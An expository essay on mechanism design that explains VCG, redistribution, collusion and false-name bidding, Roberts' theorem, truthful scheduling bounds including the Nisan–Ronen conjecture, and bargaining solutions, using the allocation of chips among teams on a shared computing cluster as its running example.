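The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that no mechanism for quasi-linear agents can in general be truthful, always choose efficiently and always have payments that sum to zero, all at once, as *Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms through Neural Networks* (2018) recounts.

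A mechanism can return part of the surplus if each agent's rebate doesn't depend on its own report. The computer scientist Ruggiero Cavallo proposed giving each of n agents 1/n of the smallest total payment possible given the others' reports. Suppose the administrator knows that only A can gain from X and only B and C can gain from Y. If A reports 10 and C reports 5, the payments total at least 5 whatever B reports, so B's rebate is 5/3. C's rebate is 4/3, because B reports 4 and the payments would total at least 4 whatever C reported. A gets nothing, because the payments would have been zero if A had reported 4 or less. The rebates return 3 of the 9 credits.

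Larger groups can do much better. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) considers n agents deciding whether to build a shared project that costs 1, when each agent values it at between 0 and 1. Returning exactly the right amount requires the total of all the reports, but an agent's rebate cannot depend on its own report. Guo's mechanism replaces that report with one drawn from the other agents' reports and averages over the possible draws. It then estimates the resulting error, the error in that estimate, and so on.

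Guo's mechanism guarantees, even in the worst case, a share of the maximum possible welfare that approaches 1 as the number of agents, n, grows. Researchers had been trying since 2012 to settle whether this was possible, and the best earlier guarantee for arbitrary values approached only one half. But the loss shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log log n, and with three agents no mechanism of this kind can guarantee more than two thirds of the maximum. Guo also doesn't require every agent to benefit from taking part, so some may prefer not to.

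A designer can also accept a few inefficient decisions in return for a balanced budget. For allocating an object, *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) finds truthful mechanisms with a balanced budget that reach 99% efficiency with 14 or more agents. For a utilitarian, this can be better than an efficient decision that wastes the payments.

### Collusion and false identities

The proof that honest reporting is best considers one agent at a time, so it does not rule out collusion. In state 1 of the opening example, Y is worth only 1 each to B and C. If they agree to report 11 each, Y wins by 22 to 10, and neither pays anything because the other's report alone would have been enough for Y to win. Total value falls from 10 to 2. The agreement needs no enforcement, because neither B nor C can gain by breaking it.

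Auctions have the same weakness. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder will pay $2 billion for a pair of spectrum licences but has no use for a single licence. Two other bidders want one licence each and value it at $0.5 billion. They should lose, but if they each bid $2 billion, they win both licences and pay nothing.

A single bidder can do the same by pretending to be two. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes a bidder that values each of two goods at 7, facing a rival that wants only the pair and values it at 12. Under one name, the bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If it bids for each good under a different name, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, so the bidder pays 10 in total.

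Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of several goods can always be efficient and also make it a dominant strategy to bid honestly under one name. With the same numbers, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose two separate bidders each want a different good and value it at 7, while the rival values the pair at 12. The two bidders should win. Either would still win with a value just above 5, so neither can be made to pay more than about 5.
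2. A single bidder that values both goods at 7 each must therefore get the pair for about 10 at most, or it would split its bid between two names.
3. A bidder that values the goods at 5.5 each should lose to the rival, by 11 to 12. But it can claim to value them at 7 each and win the pair for about 10, so it gains by lying.

These problems disappear in auctions where the goods are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces a bidder's demand for another. Chips often don't meet this condition, because a training job may need a whole block of them and have no use for part of one.

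Auction rules that prevent bidders from using false names can greatly reduce welfare. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) reports that, under reasonable conditions, no false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the greatest possible total value. With nine items, that is one fifth. Using VCG and tolerating some cheating may be better. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) notes that VCG's total value stays within a constant factor of the best possible if additional items are worth less to a bidder the more it already has. A company can do better still by checking which team owns each account, but this is much harder in an open market, where an AI agent may be able to create new identities easily.

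### Why weighted sums are special

Payments can implement the utilitarian sum, but not every moral objective. In any truthful mechanism, the other agents' reports in effect set the price agent i faces for each option. If an option's price also depended on i's own report, i would submit whichever report made that option cheapest.

Suppose the mechanism chooses option a when i's values are v, and option b when they are v′. Writing p(a) and p(b) for the prices, honesty is best in both cases only if

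v(a) − p(a) ≥ v(b) − p(b) and v′(b) − p(b) ≥ v′(a) − p(a).

Adding the two inequalities removes the prices and leaves

v′(b) − v′(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a).

Economists call this condition *weak monotonicity*. If a change in one agent's values moves the outcome from a to b, that agent's value for b minus its value for a cannot have fallen. The utilitarian rule satisfies the condition because, with the other agents' values fixed, b can overtake a in total value only if that difference rises. *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation* (2006) shows that in many settings the condition is also sufficient for a truthful mechanism to exist.

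In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts proved a stronger result for cases where values are unrestricted. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state its conditions exactly. There must be at least three options, each agent's value for each option can be any real number, and every option must win for some combination of values. Any rule that a truthful mechanism can implement then chooses an option a that maximises

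Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ(a) − κ(a),

where the weights λᵢ are fixed, non-negative and not all zero, and κ(a) is a fixed handicap for option a. If the designer treats all options alike, the handicaps drop out and only the weights remain. Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and putting all the weight on one agent gives a dictatorship.

A weighted version of VCG implements these rules, and honest reporting is still a dominant strategy. Suppose B's values count double in the earlier example. Y then scores 2 × 4 + 5 = 13 and beats X, which scores 10. B's report lowers the others' total value by 5, and the mechanism divides this by B's weight, so B pays 2.5. C's report lowers the others' weighted total from 10 to 8, so C pays 2.

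Many attractive objectives are not weighted sums. For example, maximising the product of the teams' values, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms, favours more equal outcomes. Suppose option P is worth 1 to team A and 8 to team B, and option Q is worth 3 to each. The product rule picks Q, by 9 to 8. Now add 10 to A's value for both options. A still prefers Q by 2 credits, so it behaves as before under any mechanism, but the product rule now picks P, by 88 to 39. The same reasoning applies to maximin, which also depends on the levels of the agents' values and not only on the differences between options.

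Relaxing the standard of behaviour from dominant strategies to Nash equilibrium doesn't make the product rule implementable. *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments* (Laffont and Maskin, 1982) studies quasi-linear agents choosing the level of a public good. Under its conditions, both standards allow the same public decisions, although the payments can differ. Both allow a rule that maximises a weighted sum of the agents' values, but not one that maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of those values.

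Roberts' conditions are demanding, and when they don't hold, other truthful rules become possible. If there are only two options, a majority vote is truthful, though it ignores the size of each agent's gain. Limits on the agents' values can also allow other rules. Mishra and Sen describe a truthful rule for two agents and options a, b and c, with all values between 0 and 1. It usually maximises a sum of the agents' values, with a handicap for option a. But it always picks c if agent 1 prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and agent 2 prefers b to c by at least 0.5, even if agent 2's preference is stronger.

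The theorem also doesn't cover allocating chips when each team cares only about its own share. Suppose the administrator gives a block to A if A's value exceeds the square of B's, and otherwise to B, and charges the winner the lowest value that would have won. This rule is truthful for the same reason as a second-price auction, but it doesn't maximise a weighted sum. Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, hope their new proof will help extend the result to restricted settings such as auctions and scheduling.

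Quasi-linearity may fail too. A team with a limited budget might pay 5 credits more for faster networking than for storage when storage is free, but only 2 more when storage costs 8. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018) study such preferences in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*. They assume that there are at least three options, that agents can have any quasi-linear preferences, and that all or all but one of them might also have a preference in which the extra amount they would pay for a better option depends on the price of the worse one. They show that a truthful mechanism without lotteries must then be a dictatorship at fixed prices if it lets every option win, never pays the agents, and never leaves them worse off than they would be with their least favourite option for free. They mention points-based allocation schemes as one place where quasi-linearity can fail, so a cluster that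 runs on internal credits may be affected.

### When willingness to pay isn't welfare

Even when VCG works as intended, it maximises total willingness to pay, which can differ from total welfare. Let wᵢ be the welfare team i gets from an option and mᵢ the welfare it gets from one more credit. The team will pay up to wᵢ/mᵢ credits for the option, so VCG picks the option with the greatest sum of wᵢ/mᵢ. This option is guaranteed to have the greatest total welfare only if mᵢ is the same for every team.

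In the earlier case, X is worth 10 credits to A, and Y is worth 4 to B and 5 to C. Suppose A's team has a large budget and gets 1 unit of welfare from each extra credit, while the other two teams are short of credits and get 3 units. X then adds 10 units of welfare and Y adds 12 + 15 = 27, but VCG still picks X.

A weighted VCG mechanism with weights equal to mᵢ would pick Y. But the administrator cannot learn these weights from the agents' choices, because if wᵢ and mᵢ both double, the team is willing to pay exactly as much as before. Payments therefore have the same problem as lotteries. They give the administrator a common unit, the credit, but the administrator still needs an outside judgement about how much a credit matters to each team.

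Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) point out in *Redistribution through Markets* that the standard model of mechanism design implicitly assumes that everyone values money equally. In effect, it uses the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The criterion therefore approves selling X to A for 9 credits even if B and C receive none of those credits.

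They illustrate the consequences with a market that has equally many buyers and sellers, whose values for the good are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If money is worth four times as much to a seller as to a buyer, supply equals demand at a price of 0.2, and total welfare is 0.64 per buyer–seller pair. A price of 0.5 raises that to 0.875. Fewer buyers trade, and a lottery determines which sellers do, but the sellers who trade receive much more money. Giving up some efficiency can therefore increase total welfare.

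### Leaving fairness to budgets and taxes

The best reply is that a mechanism for allocating chips doesn't have to correct every inequality. The administrator could first set the teams' budgets so that a credit matters about equally to all of them, and then make each decision by willingness to pay. In a national economy, income tax would take the place of the budgets.

A theorem by the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz supports this division of labour. If people differ only in their ability to earn, and their preferences among goods don't depend on how much they work, a government that can set income tax freely has no reason to distort the markets for goods. For example, even if poorer people buy less healthcare, giving them money is more efficient in this model than subsidising healthcare.

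*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to people with different tastes, but only under three further conditions. Taste must not affect how much good an extra unit of income does, the planner must not give some people more weight because of their tastes, and taste must be statistically independent of earning ability. If any of these conditions fails, intervening in the market can improve on income tax alone.

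For example, two people may have the same low income, but one needs expensive medical care. That person gains more from extra money, but an income tax treats them both the same. Doligalski and colleagues find that it can then be best to subsidise small purchases of such a good and tax large ones. The subsidy helps poor people with high needs, while the tax raises money from those who can afford to buy a lot.

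The cluster has a similar problem. Two teams may have equal budgets even though one needs ten times as many chips to finish its work. If the administrator offers larger budgets to needier teams, every agent has a reason to exaggerate its team's needs. Dworczak and colleagues make the same point about markets, where private information and voluntary participation prevent a planner from simply redistributing money beforehand.

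Designing the market to help those in need also requires information the planner may not have. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) notes that a high willingness to pay can reflect a strong taste for the good or a high income, and the planner may be unable to tell which. *Obstacles to Redistribution Through Markets and One Solution* shows that demand alone does not reveal what the planner needs to know about how people value the good and money. The planner can recover this information if the good's quality is observable and varies for reasons unrelated to the buyers. An administrator who sets teams' credit budgets does not know what else each team needs its credits for, although they know how many it has.

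## Reducing the heaviest burden

The last section ruled out maximin when agents can value options in any way, because their behaviour reveals only the differences between their values, not the levels. That argument fails when the administrator is sharing out work, because a team with no work has no burden, which gives the scale a natural zero. For years, the oldest open problem in algorithmic mechanism design, the branch of computer science that studies algorithms whose inputs come from self-interested agents, was whether a truthful mechanism can limit the heaviest burden.

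### Sharing out jobs

Suppose the company has a list of maintenance jobs, such as security scans, that the teams have to run on their own machines. A job might take one hour on team A's machine and three on team B's. Each agent knows its own team's times, but the administrator doesn't. An agent's payoff is the credits it receives minus the hours its machine spends on the jobs. The administrator wants to minimize the *makespan*, the longest workload on any machine. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, by Nisan and Ronen, made this the central problem of the field.

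In *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness*, Mu'alem and Schapira (2015) trace maximin to the philosopher John Rawls and treat minimising the largest cost as its counterpart for burdens. The match is partial because the makespan leaves out payments. Suppose A does ten hours of work for 11 credits, while B and C do nothing and receive nothing. A has the heaviest workload but the highest payoff, so a welfarist who wants to help the worst-off team has no reason to lighten A's load. Minimising the makespan makes more moral sense if credits can't make up for the burden, perhaps because a team whose machine is busy all night misses its own deadline. It also suits someone who thinks no team should carry too much of the shared work, whatever it earns.

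Here the VCG mechanism gives each job to the machine that reports the shortest time and pays it the second-shortest reported time. This minimises total hours, but not the makespan. In an example from *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026), there are n jobs and n machines, and each job takes one hour on machine 1 and slightly longer on any other. VCG gives every job to machine 1, which works for n hours. If each machine took one job, they would all finish in little more than an hour.

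VCG's heaviest load is at most n times the optimum. If the best schedule keeps each of the n machines to T hours or less, its total is at most nT hours. VCG's total is no higher, so no machine works more than nT hours under VCG.

### Why honesty can double the longest workload

Nisan and Ronen prove that even with two machines, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a makespan less than twice the shortest possible. Suppose there are four jobs, each of which takes an hour on either machine, and the mechanism gives jobs 1 and 2 to A and jobs 3 and 4 to B. Then A's times change:

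| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's hours before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A's hours after | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| B's hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A could now do jobs 1, 2 and 3 in 1.03 hours, leaving B with a single hour of work. But weak monotonicity, which every truthful mechanism satisfies, prevents this. Let aⱼ be 1 if A gets job j before the change and 0 otherwise, let tⱼ be A's time for the job, and let a′ⱼ and t′ⱼ be the same quantities after the change. For jobs, the condition is

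Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)(t′ⱼ − tⱼ) ≤ 0.

Taking job 1 or 2 away from A would add 0.99 to the sum, and giving A job 3 or 4 would add 0.01, so only the original allocation keeps the sum at or below zero. B therefore still works for 2 hours when 1.03 would have been possible, and the ratio approaches 2 as the changes of 0.01 shrink towards zero.

This is again because prices can't depend on an agent's own report. For A to accept job 3 as well, the mechanism would have to pay it at least 1.01 credits extra. With that payment, A could have made a profit before the change, when job 3 cost it only 1 credit, by reporting the new times.

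Starting from an uneven split doesn't help. If B gets all four jobs, raising A's times slightly leaves B with 4 hours of work when about 2 is possible. If B gets three, we can also cut B's time for one of them to almost nothing, with tiny changes to its other times to prevent ties. B keeps all three jobs and works for about 2 hours, although the two machines could have finished in about 1.

### The Nisan–Ronen conjecture

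For two machines, VCG's guarantee of twice the optimum is therefore the best possible. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that, for any number n of machines, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee better than n times the optimum.

Researchers first raised the bound from 2 to 2.41, and Koutsoupias and Vidali raised it to 2.618 in *A lower bound of 1 + φ for truthful scheduling mechanisms*. More than a decade later, Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças (2020) reached 2.755 in *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling*, and Dobzinski and Shaulker (2020) reached 3 in *Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling*. These bounds still allowed a mechanism that stays within four times the optimum even with a thousand machines. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2020) ruled this out in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* by proving a bound of 1 + √(n − 1) for n machines, which is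 about 11 for a hundred machines. They proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023).

The proof uses jobs that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. Suppose machine A shares one such job with each of machines B, C and D, and each job takes B, C or D one hour. The mechanism gives A a job if A's time is below a threshold for that job, and gives it to the other machine if A's time is above. Under VCG the threshold is one hour. If A's times are all just below it, A gets all three jobs and works for almost 3 hours, although B, C and D could have done one each. If there is also a one-hour job that only A can do, A works for almost 4 hours, although every machine could have finished within 1 hour. With n machines, the same arrangement gives a ratio of almost n.

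A different mechanism could protect A by lowering its thresholds, but A's rivals would then win jobs from it more easily, so one of them could take A's place at the centre of a similar arrangement. The proof also shows that a mechanism can't always protect A by considering the jobs together and taking some away when A is about to get them all. If each pair of machines shares enough jobs, there is some selection of jobs for which the machine at the centre has high thresholds and still gets every one.

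The factor of n comes entirely from requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy, and it would remain even with unlimited computing power. If the administrator knew all the times, an exhaustive search would find the best schedule, and a fast algorithm would come within a factor of 2 of it. An administrator who requires a deterministic truthful mechanism and judges it by its worst case can do no better for the most burdened team than to use the utilitarian mechanism.

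### What randomisation adds

Randomised mechanisms can be truthful in two senses. A *universally truthful* mechanism picks a deterministic truthful mechanism at random and runs it, so honesty is best even for an agent that knows which one was picked. A mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if honesty maximises each agent's average payoff over the mechanism's random choices, whatever the others report. Every universally truthful mechanism is also truthful in expectation, but not the other way round. Truthfulness in expectation assumes that agents care only about their average payoff, so a risk-averse agent might still lie.

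Nisan and Ronen give a universally truthful mechanism for two machines. For each job, a coin toss picks a favoured machine, which gets the job unless it would take more than 4/3 as long as the other. The expected makespan is at most 7/4 of the optimum, whereas no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee less than twice the optimum.

Until September 2026, known results left open the possibility that randomisation could do far more than this when there are many machines. The best guarantees grew in proportion to n, but Mu'alem and Schapira's lower bound, which covers both kinds of truthfulness, was only 2 − 1/n. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) then proved a lower bound of more than (n − 1)/12 for universally truthful mechanisms that draw from a discrete distribution.

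Three papers improved on this in November. Li proved a lower bound of (n + 1)/2 for all mechanisms that are truthful in expectation, and hence for all universally truthful ones, as did Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*. Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) reached the same bound in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, with a proof they developed in extensive discussions with AI models, mainly OpenAI's ChatGPT 6. The bound holds even if the mechanism can split a job among several machines.

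| Type of mechanism | Lower bound on the ratio | Best known guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic and truthful | n | n |
| Universally truthful | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 plus a term of order √(n log n) |
| Truthful in expectation | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 for seven or more machines |
| Truthful, with jobs that can be split | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

Li also found the exact ratios for mechanisms that are truthful in expectation, which are about 1.506 for two machines and 2 for three. The cases of four, five and six machines remain open.

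Randomisation therefore roughly halves the worst case, from 100 times the optimum to about 50 with a hundred machines. To see where (n + 1)/2 comes from, suppose again that A shares one job with each of the other n − 1 machines and has one job that only it can do, and that every job takes an hour. If the mechanism allocates each shared job separately, it treats the two machines alike, so each gets the job with probability one half. A's expected workload is then 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours, although the jobs could be assigned so that every machine works one hour.

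Li shows that a mechanism can't improve the guarantee by considering all the jobs together, even though doing so would reveal that A has too much to do. Li takes any family of mechanisms that is truthful in expectation and has a finite guarantee for every number of jobs, and constructs a limiting version with the same guarantee. In this version, a machine's chance of getting a job depends only on the times for that job.

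For each job, the universally truthful mechanism in the table excludes any machine that would take more than twice as long as the fastest, then picks one of the rest with probability proportional to 1/t², where t is the machine's time on that job. If a job takes machine A one hour, B 1.5 hours and C 3 hours, the mechanism excludes C and gives A a 69% chance of getting the job and B a 31% chance. When one machine is slightly faster at everything, the jobs spread out almost evenly, whereas VCG would give them all to that machine.

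The guarantees for randomised mechanisms refer to the longest workload, averaged over the random draws. Giving all the jobs to one team chosen by lot would equalise the teams' expected workloads, but it would score badly on this measure because one team always ends up doing everything.

### Benefits are harder to share than burdens

If the administrator is handing out benefits and wants to maximise the smallest one, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum. Mu'alem and Schapira prove this with two agents and two goods. In a version of their example, the goods are two blocks of chips, P and Q:

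| | A's value for P | A's value for Q | B's value for P | B's value for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| State 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In state 1, the worse-off team gets a value of 1 if A receives P and B receives Q, and 0.1 if the blocks are swapped. In state 2, the worse-off team gets 0.01 if A receives P and B receives Q, and 0.1 if the blocks are swapped. Giving both blocks to one team leaves the other with nothing. A mechanism that always achieves more than a tenth of the best possible minimum must therefore give B block Q in state 1 and block P in state 2.

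Such a mechanism violates weak monotonicity because B moves from Q to P even though B's value for P minus its value for Q has fallen from 3 to 0.09. Replacing 0.1 and 0.01 with smaller numbers rules out any other fraction in the same way.

Burdens are easier to handle than benefits because a low total limits the heaviest burden, so VCG can guarantee that the heaviest burden is within a factor of n of the optimum. A high total benefit can still leave one team with nothing.

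### When exact solutions are possible

If machines differ only in speed, a truthful mechanism can minimise the makespan exactly, a result Wang and colleagues credit to Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos. In this version everyone knows the size of each job, and each agent's only private information is its machine's time per unit of work. Weak monotonicity then requires only that a machine never gets more work by reporting that it is slower.

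Mu'alem and Schapira's proof for a similar problem, routing traffic through a network, shows why the best schedule meets this condition. Suppose a machine's time per unit rises from c to c′ and its work rises from k to k′ units. The new schedule's makespan is at least k′c′, but under the old schedule the slower machine would work for only kc′. If it were the busiest machine under the old schedule, that schedule would have a shorter makespan than the new one, so the new one wouldn't be the best. If some other machine were the busiest, the old schedule's makespan would be the same as before the change. Slowing a machine can't shorten any schedule's makespan, so the old schedule would still be among the best, and a suitable tie-breaking rule would keep it.

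This reasoning applies only if a machine becomes faster at every job or slower at every job. It doesn't cover the four-job example, where A became faster at two jobs and slower at the other two. In an intermediate case, each job takes one of two publicly known times, "high" or "low". Christodoulou and colleagues report that a deterministic truthful mechanism can then stay within twice the optimum, but that none can guarantee less than 1.1 times the optimum.

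Nisan and Ronen show that if the administrator can measure how long each job actually took and wait to pay until the jobs have finished, truthful mechanisms can achieve the shortest possible makespan, even if every machine has a different time for every job. The administrator compensates each machine for the hours it actually spent and adds a bonus that shrinks as the makespan grows. For each machine's bonus, the administrator calculates the makespan from that machine's actual times and the other machines' reported times. A machine then gets the highest payoff when the makespan is shortest, so it has no reason to mislead the administrator or work slowly. On a computing cluster, where run times are easy to log, this may be more useful than a mechanism that relies on reports alone.

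### Yes-or-no preferences

Maximin can also be truthful for benefits, without payments, if agents either want something or don't. *Truthful Cake Sharing* (Bei, Lu and Suksompong, 2021) studies agents who share part of a divisible resource, such as the contents of a cache. It uses *leximin*, a refinement of maximin that makes the smallest benefit as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

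Suppose a shared cache has room for 4 terabytes of data. Team A wants 4 terabytes and team B wants 5, with 2 terabytes in common. Leximin stores the 2 common terabytes and 1 more for each team, so each team gets 3 of the terabytes it wants.

A's agent could try to get more by claiming that its team doesn't need the common data. Leximin would then store the 2 terabytes that only A wants and use the other 2 for B. If those 2 were the common data, A would have all 4 terabytes it wants. To prevent this, the mechanism blocks each team from data its agent didn't request, which leaves A with only 2 terabytes. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If A's agent also requests a terabyte that only B wants, leximin stores the 3 terabytes that both agents request and half a terabyte more for each team. A then gets only 2.5 terabytes that it wants.

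Bei and colleagues prove that, with blocking, leximin is truthful for any number of agents. *Fair mixing* (2017), an earlier paper on the same rule, covers lotteries over shared options that each agent either likes or doesn't. These cases are easier because an agent has no strength of preference to exaggerate. It can only hide that it wants something or claim to want something it doesn't. The rule also avoids comparing welfare between teams by counting every wanted terabyte equally, even if one team needs its data far more urgently.

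Leximin guarantees each of n agents at least α/(n − (n − 1)α) of what it wants, where α is the share of the resource that the mechanism can select. With five teams and room for half the data, each team gets at least one sixth of the data it wants. No truthful mechanism can guarantee more if it ignores where the wanted parts lie in the resource. Without blocking, no such mechanism can both be Pareto efficient and guarantee every agent a positive share. The product rule from the last section is truthful here for two agents, but not in general.

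For indivisible goods and yes-or-no preferences, however, *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) cites a proof that no deterministic, Pareto-efficient mechanism can always stop a group from misreporting in a way that helps one member and harms none of the others.

### Typical cases

VCG's ratio can be well below its worst case of n, in which the busiest machine works n times longer than necessary. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a result that the ratio grows only in proportion to log n/log log n under certain assumptions, mainly that the times are independent and that each job's time has the same distribution on every machine. For a hundred machines this expression is about 3, though the ratio could be a constant multiple of that. Under these assumptions the fastest machine varies from job to job, so VCG spreads the work around.

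Real clusters may not look like this. If one team has newer chips, its machine could be the fastest for almost every job, and VCG would overload it much as in Li's example. The proof that every deterministic truthful mechanism has a bad case uses much less natural inputs, with a very large number of jobs that only two machines can do, so it does not show how often a mechanism other than VCG would do badly in practice.

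Knowing how likely different times are doesn't entirely remove the conflict with honesty. In Mu'alem and Schapira's example with two machines and three jobs, no deterministic mechanism can achieve a ratio below 1.2, even though the agents and the designer know these probabilities and honesty only has to be best on average over the other agent's possible times.

Records of past jobs may help more. The September paper by Anastasiadis and colleagues describes a truthful mechanism that uses predicted times as well as the agents' reports. Its result stays within a constant factor of the optimum if the predictions are accurate, and within a factor of order n if they are wrong.

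## Dividing a resource equally

Suppose only teams A and B are using the cluster tonight, and the administrator wants to treat them equally. This could mean giving each team the same number of chips, or dividing the chips so that the teams are equally well off. These aims conflict when chips benefit one team more than the other. Equal welfare may seem the better aim, because chips matter only for what the teams can do with them, but it is much harder to implement.

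### Three ways to divide by welfare

Economists often study dividing a resource by welfare as a *bargaining problem*. If two agents agree, they can reach any pair of welfare levels in some feasible set. If they don't, each gets nothing. A *bargaining solution* picks one pair from every such set. The egalitarian solution gives both agents the highest equal level of welfare possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, such as 60%. The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the two welfare levels.

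Suppose team A gets a share x of the chips and its welfare is 2x, so every chip helps it equally. Team B gets the rest and its welfare is √(1 − x), so its first chips help it far more than its last.

| Solution | Condition | A's share | A's welfare | B's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 2x = √(1 − x) | 39% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | x = √(1 − x) | 62% | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Nash | 2x√(1 − x) as large as possible | 67% | 1.33 | 0.58 |

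The Kalai–Smorodinsky condition divides each team's welfare by its maximum, which is 2 for A and 1 for B.

### Why all three fail

The egalitarian solution fails because an agent's choices don't reveal the scale of its welfare. If A's welfare were x instead of 2x, A's share under the solution would rise from 39% to 62%, but A would behave the same. *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem* (Vartiainen, 2006) proves that any solution satisfying Maskin monotonicity must be unaffected by such changes of scale.

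The other two solutions do ignore them. But J. V. Howard argued in 1992 that the Nash solution still violates monotonicity, using an example that Haake and Trockel (2007) restate in *On Maskin monotonicity of solution based social choice rules*. Two agents negotiate over plans S and V. Plan S is worth 1 to each of them. Plan V is worth 2 to B, but to A it is worth 0 in state 1 and 0.75 in state 2. The product of the two agents' values is 1 for S in both states and rises from 0 to 1.5 for V, so the Nash solution switches from S to V. But S has not fallen in either agent's ranking, since it is A's favourite in both states and B's preferences don't change.

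Dividing chips leads to the same problem. If each team's welfare equals its share, both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions split the chips equally. Now suppose B's welfare changes to the square root of its share, making B risk-averse. Both before and after this change, getting half the chips for certain is at least as good for B as any lottery that gives it half or less on average. The equal split has therefore not fallen in either team's ranking, yet the Nash solution now gives A 67% of the chips and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 62%.

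Vartiainen shows that no cleverer formula would help. The theorem covers two agents who share a cake, can use lotteries, and may have any continuous welfare function that rises with their share. A solution is symmetric if it gives both agents the same welfare whenever swapping their welfare levels would leave the feasible set unchanged. No solution that is symmetric and Pareto-optimal, and that always picks a single pair of welfare levels, is implementable in Nash equilibrium. The proof first shows that any implementable rule with these two properties must accept the Nash division:

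1. Rescale both agents' welfare so that the Nash division gives each of them 1. No feasible pair of welfare levels then adds up to more than 2.
2. Raise the agents' welfare from other divisions until every division of the whole cake gives a total of exactly 2. The problem is now symmetric, so the rule must accept the outcomes that give each agent 1, including the Nash division.
3. Undo the increases. This makes other divisions less attractive and leaves the Nash division where it was, so a monotonic rule must still accept it.

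A rule that picks only one pair would therefore have to be the Nash solution, which is not monotonic.

A rule that allows several divisions can be implemented. Vartiainen finds the smallest rule that is symmetric, Pareto-optimal and implementable. It allows every efficient outcome that both agents like at least as much as tossing a coin for the whole cake. In the example from the table, A accepts any share of at least 50%, and B accepts any division that gives A at most 75%. The rule therefore allows any share for A from 50% to 75%. This wide range still excludes the equal-welfare division, where A gets 39%.

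### Changing the outcomes or the order of moves

Haake and Trockel respond to Howard by making whole bargaining solutions, instead of plans, the outcomes that agents choose among. In state 1 of Howard's example, the Nash solution and the solution "always S" both lead to S, so the rule accepts both. In state 2 the rule rejects "always S", but monotonicity still holds because B now ranks "always S", which gives B 1, below the Nash solution, which gives B 2. Haake and Trockel prove that with three or more agents, every Pareto-efficient bargaining solution is implementable in this form. However, the mechanism may end with the instruction "apply the Nash solution", which an administrator can't carry out without knowing the agents' welfare.

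Another approach is to have the agents move in turn and assume that each always does what is best for itself from that point on, which is called a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. Howard found such a mechanism for the Nash solution, and Moulin found one for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Vartiainen notes that sufficiently complex mechanisms can implement practically any bargaining solution this way, except those that depend on the scale of welfare, such as the egalitarian solution. In *On non-cooperative foundation and implementation of the Nash solution*, Duman and Trockel (2016) derive the Nash solution from a modified game of alternating offers, but conclude that this amounts to implementation only in very rare cases.

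### The multimatum

Federico Echenique and Matías Núñez propose a simpler sequential mechanism for two agents in *Compromise by "multimatum"*. For each agent, they score an option by the fraction of all options that the agent ranks no higher than it. Their *compromise rule* picks the option whose lower score between the two agents is highest.

Suppose the cluster needs maintenance at some moment in a 12-hour night. A wants it at hour 0 and B at hour 6, and each likes a time less the further it is from its ideal. The compromise is hour 4. A likes hour 4 at least as much as any time in the 8 hours after it. B likes it at least as much as any time before hour 4 or after hour 8, which is also 8 hours in total, so both scores are 8/12, or two thirds.

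The mechanism has four steps:

1. A proposes a set of times.
2. B either picks a time from the set, which ends the game, or rejects the set.
3. If B rejects it, B proposes another set, which must be at least as large as A's.
4. A has to pick a time from B's set.

In equilibrium, A proposes all the times from hour 0 to hour 4 and from hour 8 to hour 12, 8 hours in all. B's best options in this set are hour 4 and hour 8, and it picks hour 4. Rejecting the set wouldn't help, because B would have to offer at least 8 hours. Even if it offered everything from hour 4 onwards, A would choose hour 4.

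A can't do better by being less generous. If it offered only the first three and last three hours of the night, hoping for hour 3, B would reject the offer and propose the six hours from hour 6 onwards, and A would have to accept hour 6. A more generous offer would let B choose a time closer to its own ideal.

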